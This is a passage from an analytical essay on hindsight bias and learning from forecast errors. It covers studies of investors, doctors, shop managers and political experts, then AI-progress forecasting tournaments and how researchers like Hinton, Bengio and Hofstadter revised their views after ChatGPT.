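Biais and Weber tested their model in *Hindsight Bias, Risk Perception, and Investment Performance*. In an experiment with 66 students at Mannheim University, hindsight bias lowered estimates of volatility, which is how much prices move. This is unusually direct evidence for the last step of Fischhoff's argument, since underestimating volatility makes ranges too narrow.

They also tested 85 investment bankers in London and Frankfurt and found that the more biased ones performed worse, even after controlling for location, information, overconfidence and experience. This is still a correlation, and as in the painting study, the more biased people may have known less. Controlling for experience only partly solves this problem, because bankers with equal experience can differ a great deal in what they know.

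Merkle (2017), in *Financial overconfidence over time*, repeatedly surveyed clients of a British online broker and matched their answers with their trades. He separated overconfidence into overprecision (giving ranges that are too narrow), overplacement (thinking oneself better than others), and overestimation (expecting better results than one gets). Investors who rated themselves above others traded more. Overprecision and overestimation affected how well investors diversified.

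The surveys began in September 2008, just before the worst of the financial crisis, and only about half of the later returns fell within the ranges that investors had given with 90% confidence. Merkle reports that both past success and hindsight contributed to later overconfidence. The two are easy to confuse in market data because both make an investor more confident. An investor whose shares have risen has some reason to trust her judgment, but she may also wrongly remember being sure that they would rise. Only a forecast she recorded beforehand can show how much of her confidence is justified.

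### Physicians at case conferences

At a clinicopathologic conference, a young doctor studies a deceased patient's file, without the autopsy report, and presents the case to the hospital's medical staff. The doctor lists several possible diagnoses and chooses one. Then the pathologist who did the autopsy announces the correct diagnosis. Hospitals pick difficult cases for these meetings, so the presenter is often wrong.

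Arkes (2013) describes a study in which Dawson and colleagues (1988) interrupted eight of these conferences. Half of the audience gave a probability for each of five diagnoses before the pathologist announced the correct one. The other half did so afterwards, answering as if they had not heard it. The study used the design of Fischhoff's second experiment, but with professionals judging real cases in their own field.

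The researchers divided the doctors by experience and the cases by difficulty, making four groups. In three of them, doctors who knew the correct diagnosis gave it a higher probability than those who did not, and the gap averaged about 12 percentage points. For example, if doctors who did not know the diagnosis had given it 30%, those who knew it would have given it 42%, and the surprise would have fallen from 1.7 bits to 1.3.

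The exception was the most senior physicians, who did not show hindsight bias on the four hardest cases. Arkes thinks they recognised that the disease was so rare, or its symptoms so abnormal, that they would probably have missed it. This resembles Ofir and Mazursky's finding that very surprising outcomes do not produce the usual bias. But less experienced doctors did show the bias on the same cases, so perhaps it takes considerable knowledge to see how surprising such a diagnosis is. With only four cases, the exception could also be due to chance.

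Arkes concludes that the conferences teach less than they should, because doctors who think a case was easy will think they have little to learn from it. He describes them blaming the presenter and wondering why the hospital no longer hires residents as good as they once were. His conclusion is reasonable, but Dawson and colleagues measured only the bias and did not test whether the audience did better with later patients. A doctor who wrongly thinks she would have spotted a rare disease may still recognise it next time, just as people who misremembered their population estimates went on to make better ones. The lesson she seems more likely to miss is how often good doctors get such cases wrong.

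### Managers who remember better results

People can also fail to learn from a surprise because they misremember the result. Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2022), in *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, studied the managers of a chain of food and beverage shops. Every quarter the company ranks its managers on profits, sales growth, customer service and a superior's evaluation, and pays them a bonus based on their rank, with a median of about 22% of base pay. Each manager receives the complete ranking in a table and discusses the results with a senior manager, so feedback is frequent, clear and tied to pay.

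In late 2015 the researchers asked managers at their meetings which fifth of that quarter's ranking they would finish in, offering about $22 for a correct answer. A third predicted the top fifth. In the end, 47% finished lower than they had predicted and 17% finished higher.

A manager with good reasons for optimism can still have a bad quarter, so the researchers also compared the predictions with what each manager's past ranks implied. Of the 77 managers with a long enough record for this comparison, 48% were too optimistic and 21% too pessimistic. Experience did not improve accuracy, with managers who had less than two years in the job predicting correctly 36% of the time and those with more doing so 35% of the time.

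The researchers also asked managers to recall their second-quarter rank, which they had learned roughly two months earlier, and paid them $1.50 if they were within ten places. Counting those answers as correct, 56% remembered a better rank than they had achieved and 24% remembered a worse one. Managers who had finished near the top remembered accurately. Among the rest, errors were common and averaged more than 30 places, and managers more often remembered a better rank than a worse one.

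Managers with flattering memories were also more likely to be overconfident. Among managers with the same actual performance, those who remembered doing one standard deviation better predicted a finish nearly half a quintile higher. Actual rank had about half as large an effect, which was not statistically significant. So the managers seem to have based their predictions on the ranks they remembered.

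Huffman and colleagues think the managers wanted to remember doing well. People who simply forget should err in both directions, and poor memory in general would not explain why errors were least lopsided for a bonus that depended on a group of shops instead of on the manager alone. But the researchers did not change anyone's memory, so they can't show that flattering memories caused the overconfidence. The overconfidence may instead have produced the memories, since a manager who has forgotten her rank but is sure she is good at her job may infer that it was high, just as Peter inferred his forgotten bet from what he knew later.

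Fernbach and Walters (2021) report a similar link among about 900 investors in three studies. In the first, they asked 401 investors how much they expected to beat the market, how often they traded and how they had performed. Investors remembered their past investments as better than they had been, and Fernbach and Walters argue that this makes them overconfident about the future. Conlon, an economist, notes that other researchers have found that people's expectations and memories of their own self-control are both biased.

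Huffman and colleagues asked managers to recall their results, not their predictions, so the findings are not examples of hindsight bias. Someone with hindsight bias remembers a bad result but forgets having been optimistic, and should therefore predict a more modest rank next time. The managers kept predicting high ranks, as people would if they remembered their optimism and forgot the bad result.

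### Political experts who were "almost right"

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock followed 284 people who commented or advised on political and economic trends for a living. From the 1980s he collected their probabilities for events such as the fall of governments, and he later asked some of them to recall those probabilities. They remembered giving higher probabilities to what happened than they had recorded, and remembered their rivals as having been further from the truth. This is hindsight bias in the strict sense, measured against forecasts that professionals had recorded about their own subject.

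Tetlock also tested whether experts revised their beliefs after learning what happened. Beforehand, he asked them how likely an outcome was if their own view of the world was right, how likely it was if a rival view was right, and how confident they were in their own view. He used these answers to calculate how confident each expert should be once the outcome was known. Experts who had been right changed their confidence by roughly the amount their earlier answers required, but those who had been wrong changed theirs much less than they should have.

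Tetlock had written down the experts' answers, so he knew the correct update regardless of what they later remembered. The shortfall is good evidence that they updated too little, but it does not show that hindsight bias was the cause. Tetlock found another explanation in what the experts said when he came back to them. Many knew they had been wrong but had reasons why it did not count. Some said the outcome they had predicted nearly happened. For example, observers who had expected hardliners to keep control of the Soviet Union could point to the coup of August 1991, which might have succeeded. Others said that an outside shock had upset a sound forecast, that they would be right in a few years, or that theirs was the better mistake because overrating an enemy was safer than underrating one.

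Some of these excuses are reasonable. An expert who gave the Soviet Union an 80% chance of survival allowed for its collapse. A collapse that depended on a badly organised coup is also weaker evidence against her theory than one that nothing could have prevented. But experts who had predicted correctly rarely said that they had been almost wrong. If a close call can excuse a wrong forecast, it should also make experts less confident after a correct one.

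An expert also has to remember a miss to make an excuse for it, since someone who thinks they predicted an event has no reason to say "I was almost right." For any single forecast, then, experts tend to show hindsight bias or make excuses, but not both, even though Tetlock found both in the same group of people.

### Telling the three apart

A shop manager who predicts that she will finish 50th out of 300 and then finishes 180th may learn too little about her own forecasting, for any of several reasons.

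| | Prediction she remembers | Result she remembers | Miss she remembers | Her next prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate memory | 50th | 180th | 130 places | Much lower, and less certain |
| Hindsight bias | 120th | 180th | 60 places | Much lower, but too certain |
| Flattering memory | 50th | 100th | 50 places | Still high |
| Excuse | 50th | 180th | 130 places, blamed on bad luck | Still high |

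An observer would need a forecaster's recorded prediction, actual result and memory of both to tell the last three rows apart. Huffman and colleagues had the results and the managers' memories of them, and Tetlock had the forecasts and the experts' memories of them. Boutros and colleagues had no record of what their executives remembered, and those executives could also have held such strong beliefs that even an accurately remembered miss changed little.

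Showing the manager her old prediction would correct hindsight bias but not a flattering memory of the result, which the company's ranking table could fix. Neither would address an excuse, because a manager who makes one already remembers the prediction and the result accurately.

### Forecasters with good calibration

Some forecasters do match their confidence to their accuracy. Boutros and colleagues cite Murphy and Winkler (1977), who found weather forecasters well calibrated and suggested that frequent feedback was the reason. Weather forecasters learn whether it rained the next day, hundreds of times a year, while finance chiefs wait a year for each result.

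But the number of results can't fully explain the difference. An executive with calibrated 80% ranges would miss four or more of five yearly returns less than 1% of the time, so four misses in five would be a strong reason to widen the ranges. Finance chiefs had enough information to discover their problem if they counted their misses, but the survey question doesn't require them to.

Later forecasting tournaments scored predictions automatically. From 2011, an American intelligence research agency sponsored a contest in which teams of researchers collected probabilities for hundreds of geopolitical events. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. It recruited thousands of volunteers, gave them Brier scores as the questions resolved, and randomly assigned some to short training in probabilistic reasoning and some to work in teams. Moore and colleagues report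 in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (2017) that forecasters' confidence roughly matched their accuracy over three years, although they remained slightly overconfident. The training reduced this overconfidence.

The project assigned training at random, so the improvement can be attributed to the training. The effect of feedback cannot be isolated this way, because everyone received scores and there was no comparison group. The volunteers' calibration stayed good for three years, but that does not show that feedback improved it. Unlike Tetlock's earlier experts, the volunteers had also chosen to enter a contest in which accuracy was the goal, could revise their forecasts as news arrived, and mostly answered questions that resolved within months instead of years. The calibration of the superforecasters is even weaker evidence about the effect of feedback,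 because the project selected them for their accuracy.

Scoring prevents some of the memory errors that hide a surprise. A forecaster looking at a Brier score calculated from a 10% forecast can't misremember the forecast as 26%, or the miss as a success. The forecaster can still blame a poor score on one question on bad luck, and may be right. That excuse is harder to sustain over a hundred questions, because bad luck should even out while overconfidence continues to make scores worse.

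## AI forecasts compared with results and later revisions

People who forecast AI progress have had unusually good chances to learn from surprises. Since 2019, several organisations have paid or invited people to make numerical forecasts of AI progress, often only a year or two ahead, and have then published the results beside the forecasts. Readers can therefore see how far off the forecasters were, but it is harder to tell whether they learned from their misses, because that takes at least two rounds of forecasts.

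### A test for too little learning

One miss is weak evidence about a group, just as one gold medal was weak evidence about Christiano, but the direction of many misses is better evidence. A group's median forecast is the value it thinks equally likely to prove too high or too low, so about half the results should be above an unbiased group's medians. If nine out of ten are, the group has probably been expecting too little, because an unbiased group would have nine or more of ten results on the same side only about 2% of the time. It should then raise its forecasts until the misses fall on both sides. If most of the next ten results are also above its medians, it has learned too little from the first ten.

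A more detailed version of the test uses the whole forecast instead of the median. It finds the percentile of the group's forecast at which each result fell. If the group is calibrated, these percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, checked this for 69 resolved questions. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, had commissioned the tournament in 2019 from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. Over all the questions, he found that results were not consistently higher or lower than forecast. But the forecasters had expected too little progress on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems used to score AI systems, and too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. These errors cancelled out, so the overall result depends on which questions an analyst includes. Prieto doubted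 that some of the questions had much to do with AI, since the supercomputers in the computing questions mostly run numerical simulations.

Errors in AI forecasts also tend to be correlated. A single better language model can raise scores on mathematics, exams and reading in the same week, so four misses in the same direction may reflect a single error. If the errors on n questions all have a correlation of r with one another, the questions provide about as much evidence as n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent ones. Twenty questions with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about two independent questions, and an unbiased group would miss two independent questions in the same direction half the time.

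The test is weaker still when the panel changes. If one panel's forecasts are too low in 2022 and another's are about right in 2025, forecasters may have learned, or the organisers of the second panel may have recruited people who already expected fast progress. If the new panel's forecasts are also too low, it had no earlier mistakes of its own to learn from, though its members could have read about other people's.

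Forecasters can learn from feedback only if they get it before their next forecast. Several of the best-known wrong forecasts about AI came from people who had not yet seen any results.

### Steinhardt's benchmark contests

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores that AI systems would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for $5,000 per question. Two of the benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, tested language models. MATH consists of mathematics contest problems, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level.

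*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reported the first results. The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest opened. The forecast for June 2022 was 12.7%, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, the forecast was 57.1% and the result was about 68%. Both results fell in the far upper tail of the forecast distributions. Progress was somewhat faster than forecast on a video benchmark and somewhat slower on recognising images altered to fool the system.

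The MATH result came from Google's Minerva model, and Google published it on the day the question resolved. The previous best was still about 7%, so if Google had waited one more day, the forecast would have been slightly too high. That is a good reason not to read much into one year's miss. But the publication date doesn't explain the error of several years in another forecast, which Steinhardt bought for about $2,500 from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record. The 50.3% result was around the 75th percentile of what Samotsvety expected for 2026.

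Hypermind also contributed to the miss by limiting how wide a range forecasters could give. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought there was a 40% chance that a wider range would have covered the MMLU result. He was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile.

Steinhardt could also check his own view, because he had written in 2021 that the forecasters' figure of more than 50% on MATH by 2025 seemed surprisingly high to him. A year later, he concluded that he would have done worse than they did. Without that record, he might easily have remembered agreeing with them.

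The second round is the first test of learning, because Hypermind's forecasts for June 2023 closed in August 2022, six weeks after everyone had seen the first misses. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, found that the forecasters now did well on MATH, where the result of 69.6% was inside their range. On MMLU, the result was again far above anything they had thought likely. Steinhardt had warned publicly before the deadline that their MMLU median of 72.5% was too low, since combining the strengths of two existing models would already give about 74.2%.

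The forecasters corrected the estimate they had gotten most wrong but applied too little of the lesson to the next benchmark. This fits the distinction between learning an answer and learning how far to trust one's own judgment. However, the evidence covers only two questions, and a participant in the contest wondered whether some of the forecasts had gone unrevised since 2021.

Other forecasters did better. Steinhardt registered his own forecasts in July 2022, and the results fell at his 41st percentile on MATH and his 66th on MMLU. The combined forecast on Metaculus was about as accurate. AI experts also did reasonably well when they wrote down numbers with a little money at stake. Steinhardt had thought of them as worse than the contest's forecasters in the first year, but that impression came from hallway conversations.

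Forecasters seem to have been slow to update on a related question. A reader of Steinhardt's first report remarked that Metaculus's predicted date for an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad had hardly moved after the MATH result, though he thought this might only mean that few people were forecasting on that question.

### The 2022 tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts forecast many kinds of risk and tried to persuade each other. Four of the AI questions have since resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

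| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average probability | 9.7% | 24.6% |
| Average recorded surprise | 3.7 bits | 2.2 bits |

The experts' 8.6% for an olympiad gold medal is very close to Christiano's 8%. The superforecasters' 2.3% made it a surprise of 5.4 bits.

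A calibrated forecaster's average probability in such a table should be about 50%, because results would land in the lower half of the forecast as often as in the upper half. If the four questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster would do as badly as the superforecasters about once in 1,000 times and as badly as the experts about once in 25. But all four depended on how fast language models improved. If they were really a single question, the chances would be about one in ten for the superforecasters' record and one in four for the experts'. The true chances are between these figures, so the superforecasters' record looks like bias and the experts' could be bad luck.

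Everyone made these forecasts in 2022, before any of the four questions had resolved, so the misses do not show a failure to learn from the results, though they are often quoted that way. The forecasters did get one piece of feedback during the tournament, when Minerva reached 50.3% on MATH. At about the same time, in the first stage around July, the superforecasters put the 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 at only 55%, and Steinhardt thinks they had not taken Minerva into account. By the second stage, around October, they had raised their forecasts a good deal. One participant cited Steinhardt's contest, where the forecast was 12.7% and the result was 50.3%, and concluded, "So I take that as a warning to not underestimate future progress!" This is a rare case of a forecaster using somebody else's recorded surprise, but the group's forecasts were still too low.

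Superforecasters who looked only at their overall scores could have concluded that nothing was wrong. Across all 38 resolved questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart.

### A threshold already crossed, and a panel that knew the record

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters on when a language model would match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The median respondent expected this to happen after 2030. The researchers then ran the test and found that models had already matched the virologists.

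This group had no earlier round to learn from, but its members had said beforehand how much such news should change their estimates. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic killing 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several capabilities, including this one. A researcher who surveys the panel again can therefore check whether its members updated as much as they said they should, as Tetlock did with his political experts. Crossing one threshold justifies only part of the rise to 1.5%, and the experts also thought that safeguards on the models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders would bring the risk back down to 0.4%.

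The stronger evidence of slow learning comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since 2025 with AI scientists, economists, people from industry and policy, and superforecasters. In September 2025, the institute reported that forecasters had underestimated progress on three of the benchmarks in the table above. Two months later, it asked the panel about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% at the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

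This looks like a five-year error exposed within weeks, made by people who could have known that forecasters had been erring in this direction. A reader's comment makes it look smaller. The set had only 15 problems. Before GPT-5.2, each of the top four models had solved just one, though together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five. The gap between 14% and 33% is therefore only three problems. With so few problems, a score of 33% is compatible with an underlying success rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%. The question also resolves on the best score that any model reaches, so one lucky run counts permanently. Forecasters should have allowed for that, but failing to do so is a mistake about how the question resolves and only partly a mistake about AI.

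Two further LEAP forecasts also seem to underestimate AI progress, though neither has clearly failed. In the spring of 2026 the panel forecast the longest software task that an AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The research organisation METR had measured the best AI at the time at 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, at 3 hours and 6 minutes, before the survey closed. That one model covered about five sixths of the gain that experts expected over more than eight months.

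The other concerns forecasting itself. ForecastBench, which the institute also runs, compares AI systems' forecasts with those superforecasters made in 2024. Early in 2026 the median superforecaster on the panel expected AI to beat that standard by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. By that summer, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. This falls short of beating them, and the comparison relies on extrapolating from forecasts two years old. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, describes a direct contest on Metaculus in which ten professional forecasters finished ahead of the ten best bots, by a margin far too small to be statistically significant. Professionals had won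 clearly in the same contest series as late as the second quarter of 2025.

### Forecasts that were about right or too high

Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, an online publication, invited its readers to forecast the coming year, and 421 people did. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, compared their median forecasts with what happened.

| Question | At the time of forecasting | Median forecast | Result |
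|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% (24% after OpenAI's o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering; skilled humans = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
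| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Four of the five benchmark results came in above the group's median forecast, two of them only slightly. Even if the forecasts were unbiased, four or more of the five results would fall on the same side of the median more than a third of the time, so the benchmark results don't show that the group was biased. Its forecasts about money were badly wrong, and its forecasts about public concern were wrong in the opposite direction.

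These forecasters were mostly different people from those of 2022 and had expected fast progress to begin with, so their forecasts don't show that forecasters had learned from 2022. Half of them thought that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. They were mainly early-career people who follow AI closely, so they had little in common with the superforecasters of 2022. The reasoning model o3 had also just raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, which gave them a large clue. Within the group, those who expected such machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the others and were no more accurate.

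People who expect fast AI progress can also overestimate it. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group estimated that progress on its numerical predictions had run at about 65% of the forecast pace. It had predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the scenario.

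The grading also shows how hard it can be to pin down what someone forecast. The group's published graph of how long a coding task AI could handle contained an error. Progress was 0.66 times as fast as that graph predicted, but 1.04 times as fast as the group's model had actually implied. The grading includes both figures. A forecaster relying on memory could easily settle on the second.

### How far people moved their long-range forecasts

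Long-range forecasts take decades to resolve, so until then researchers can only test how they are revised. A forecaster who expects to be persuaded of an earlier date next year should adopt that date now. Good revisions therefore should not keep moving in the same direction, and a group that shortens its timeline at every survey has probably been revising too little each time.

The longest record comes from AI Impacts, which surveys published AI researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that beat humans at every task. It ran one survey in 2022, before ChatGPT, and another in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND,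 compares the two surveys. The median date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, and the date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116.

The forecast shifted by thirteen years in a single year, which is hardly a failure to update. But it is hard to say what the respondents learned, because each survey draws a new sample of researchers and their answers seem inconsistent. The researchers expected machines to do every task better than people 69 years before full automation, and Sarma and colleagues note that rewording a question can shift the date by 10 to 15 years. Rewording can't explain a change between two surveys that used the same wording, but answers that sensitive may also change with the year's news.

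Only a few studies have surveyed the same people again. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that recontacted researchers who had answered in 2016, which its authors believed to be the first of its kind for AI. The 2019 respondents expected many milestones sooner than researchers had in 2016. Forecasts shifted towards faster progress in two comparisons, one before ChatGPT's release and one spanning it. By the second test, that is a mild sign that researchers revised their forecasts too little.

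LEAP has the best data on individuals. In the summer of 2025 and again in April or May 2026, the same 264 experts and superforecasters rated how important AI would be by 2040. They used a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The experts' average rose by 0.20, from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose by 0.39, from 7.50 to 7.89, which closed about half the gap between the two groups. Superforecasters had been further off on AI in 2022, so it makes sense that they moved more.

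However, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that 74% of individuals stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. Nobody can tell whether +0.20 was too small, because the panel had not said in 2025 how it would change its answers in response to possible events over the next nine months. The institute's next two waves, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, covered the dangers and benefits of AI.

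Other forecasters have moved their dates both earlier and later. According to Sarma and colleagues, Metaculus's forecast for general AI shortened from about 50 years away to about five years away as of 2025, or roughly 2030. By July 2026, the site's list of questions gave October 2032 for the first general AI system. The two figures aren't exactly comparable, since the first is rounded and combines more than one definition, but they suggest the forecasts have moved somewhat later.

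The AI Futures Project's forecasters lengthened their timelines during 2025, when progress was slower than in their scenario. By mid-2026, after dropping some older predictions from the count, they estimated that progress was moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, and they shortened their timelines slightly. These revisions look as they should when people respond to evidence, although the group chooses its own measures and grades its own forecasts.

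### Other reasons for low forecasts

Superforecasters do well on most questions by assuming that little will change, and in the 2022 tournament, predicting no change did at least as well as individual forecasters. But general caution about technology does not explain why their AI forecasts were too low, because the same people were far too optimistic about climate technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters also expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Something about AI in particular must therefore have misled them.

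Forecasters may have made too little use of trends. A rule that continued the current trend matched or beat individual forecasters in the tournament and did about as well as their combined forecast. Epoch AI read the reasons that a few dozen people gave for their Cybench forecasts and found that many wrote about how hard the problems were and did not extend the existing curve. But trends would not have helped in every case. MATH scores before Minerva gave no indication of a rise to 50%. The combined revenue of the three companies grew about 4.8 times in a year, while the forecasters who extrapolated mostly assumed growth of two to three times.

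Several of the worst misses happened because forecasters did not know the latest results. The superforecasters overlooked Minerva in the first stage of their tournament, the biosecurity panel did not know what existing models could do, and Hypermind's MMLU median was below what existing methods could probably reach. The revenue question gave forecasters an outdated starting figure for OpenAI, though Epoch AI estimates that a correct one would have raised the forecast to about $19 billion at most. Someone who does not know the current state of AI will forecast too low even if she remembers her last forecast accurately.

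Finally, forecasters may doubt that the scores mean much. Some in the AI Digest survey thought companies would avoid reporting high scores on Cybench because skill at hacking would draw unwelcome scrutiny. Companies did report high scores, though they may still have had that incentive. On ForecastBench, Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) points out that many who predicted an early win for AI also argued that it would prove little, because many of the questions concern weather, sports and financial data. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts and so has an interest in that argument, but the argument is reasonable. A forecaster who accepts it can rightly keep her date for general AI even when AI reaches a benchmark years earlier than she expected.

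### What the forecasters remembered

Hindsight bias could be contributing alongside these causes, but this evidence can't show whether it is. Every comparison above sets a recorded forecast against a result or a later recorded forecast, and none includes a forecast recalled from memory. Fischhoff's argument predicts slow learning of the kind that LEAP's coding forecast suggests, but we would equally expect it from people with perfect memories who don't follow AI news, or who held their first opinion very firmly, like the finance chiefs with their narrow ranges.

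LEAP would be a convenient place to test this. Before showing the 264 repeat respondents their answers from 2025, the organisers could ask them to recall those answers. If someone who had given level 7 the most weight in 2025 now recalled having favoured level 8, she would have updated her view and forgotten doing so. The organisers could also ask respondents to recall their forecasts for benchmarks that have since resolved.

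## Reactions to ChatGPT and to reasoning models

Several people who were surprised by AI progress have since publicly described what they used to expect. These descriptions are recalled forecasts, and some can be compared with an interview, post or bet from before the event.

People who say a new AI system is nothing new may be showing hindsight bias. They may also be accurately repeating what they said years earlier, or they may mean that the system involves no new science, which can be true even if nobody expected it to work so well. The remark sounds much the same in each case, so telling them apart requires checking what the person said beforehand.

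### ChatGPT's abilities and its popularity

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Developers had been able to use closely related models for months, and earlier that year OpenAI had published the main training method, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. So a well-informed person could find little new in ChatGPT's abilities and still be surprised by how many people wanted to use it.

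The people who built ChatGPT seem to have reacted this way. Will Douglas Heaven interviewed several of them for MIT Technology Review in March 2023. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, said he had expected ChatGPT to gain a following but not to become so popular with the general public. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, said the team spent so much time with these models that they forgot how surprising outsiders might find them.

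Those are memories from three months later, but bets that OpenAI employees reportedly made are closer to a record. In November 2023, Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic that employees had bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, and ChatGPT had a million users within five days. The public knows about these bets only from what employees later told reporters, but if the report is right, even the highest guess was too low by a factor of ten.

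The staff's mistake about demand doesn't show that they misjudged the model. The two are somewhat related, though, because millions of people choosing to use a chatbot is some evidence that it is more useful than its test scores suggest.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in January 2023 that ChatGPT's underlying techniques were not particularly innovative and that several other companies had similar technology. Hindsight bias is not needed to explain his reaction. His claim was about the science, and research published before ChatGPT mostly supports it. Google had shown a chatbot called LaMDA in 2021, and Meta had released its own, BlenderBot 3, in August 2022. LeCun had also long doubted that language models would lead to human-level intelligence. In 2020 he compared scaling them up to building high-altitude aeroplanes to reach the moon.

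LeCun's record on capabilities is worse. In a podcast interview in January 2022, he said that a model trained only on text, however powerful, would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, language models were answering such questions correctly. His forecast looks wrong on its most natural reading, though he could reply that a model can answer correctly without understanding tables.

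### Researchers who changed their minds in 2023

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, told the New York Times in May 2023 that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years or more away, and no longer thought so. Days later he wrote that he now expected it in 5 to 20 years, though without much confidence. In 2015 he had told Raffi Khatchadourian of the New Yorker that he did not expect such AI before 2070. That is 50 years away from about 2020, so Hinton seems to have remembered his earlier view fairly well, even after changing it by several decades.

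ChatGPT was only part of what changed Hinton's mind. He said that a Google language model's ability to explain jokes had impressed him, and that he had come to think digital computers might learn better than brains because many copies of a model can share what each one learns. He had also overestimated AI before. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they could within five years, or perhaps ten. Having both underestimated and overestimated AI progress, he had good reason to forecast a wide range with little confidence.

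Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that he had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away and now believed it might take only years or decades. He described his earlier view from memory, without citing a dated forecast, so readers cannot check it as they can check Hinton's. His actions are better evidence that he changed his mind. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and he then turned much of his research towards safety.

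In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program would beat every human at chess unless it was generally intelligent. IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion in 1997. In 2022 Hofstadter wrote in The Economist that GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, had given absurd answers to nonsense questions and had no idea how little it understood. A year later he said in a podcast interview that some of his core beliefs were collapsing. He had once thought that human-level AI was hundreds of years away.

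In that interview Hofstadter listed the chess result among the events that had shaken him, followed by AI's success at Go and translation. He could hardly have forgotten his forecast, since it was in a famous book. He also remembered the surprises, yet he took about 25 years to change his mind. Each result may have been weak evidence on its own, since a machine can play chess well without understanding anything else, but keeping a good record of forecasts doesn't guarantee a fast update.

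In January 2023, after ChatGPT had come out, the economist Bryan Caplan gave it one of his midterm exams and graded its answers a D. He then bet, at even odds, that no AI would get A's on at least five out of six of his exams before 2029. In March OpenAI released GPT-4, which earned an A on one of his midterms. Caplan admitted at once that he was surprised, and wrote that after decades of false alarms about AI, this one was real. Because he had put his bet in writing and had given ChatGPT the D himself, he could not easily claim that he had expected the result.

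### FrontierMath and ARC

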